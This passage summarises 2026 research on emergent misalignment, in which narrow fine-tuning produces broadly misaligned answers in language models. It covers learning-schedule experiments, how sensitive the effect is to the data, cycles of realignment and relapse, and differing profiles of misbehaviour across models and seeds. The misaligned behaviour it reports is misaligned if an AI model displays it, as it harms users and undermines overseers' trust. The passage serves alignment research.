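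Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules during fine-tuning to find a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broader misalignment. They found no strong example. However, the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later produce misaligned answers. This suggests that the starting model, and therefore its history, influences the result.

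By contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a handful of good examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers removed a superficial difference between the data sets while keeping their meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Changing the schedule and changing the data are different interventions, so one can have a small effect and the other a large one without contradiction.

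Most of these comparisons reduce misalignment to one number, which can make models look more alike than they are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. Models trained from different seeds could also differ in this way, even if they have the same score.
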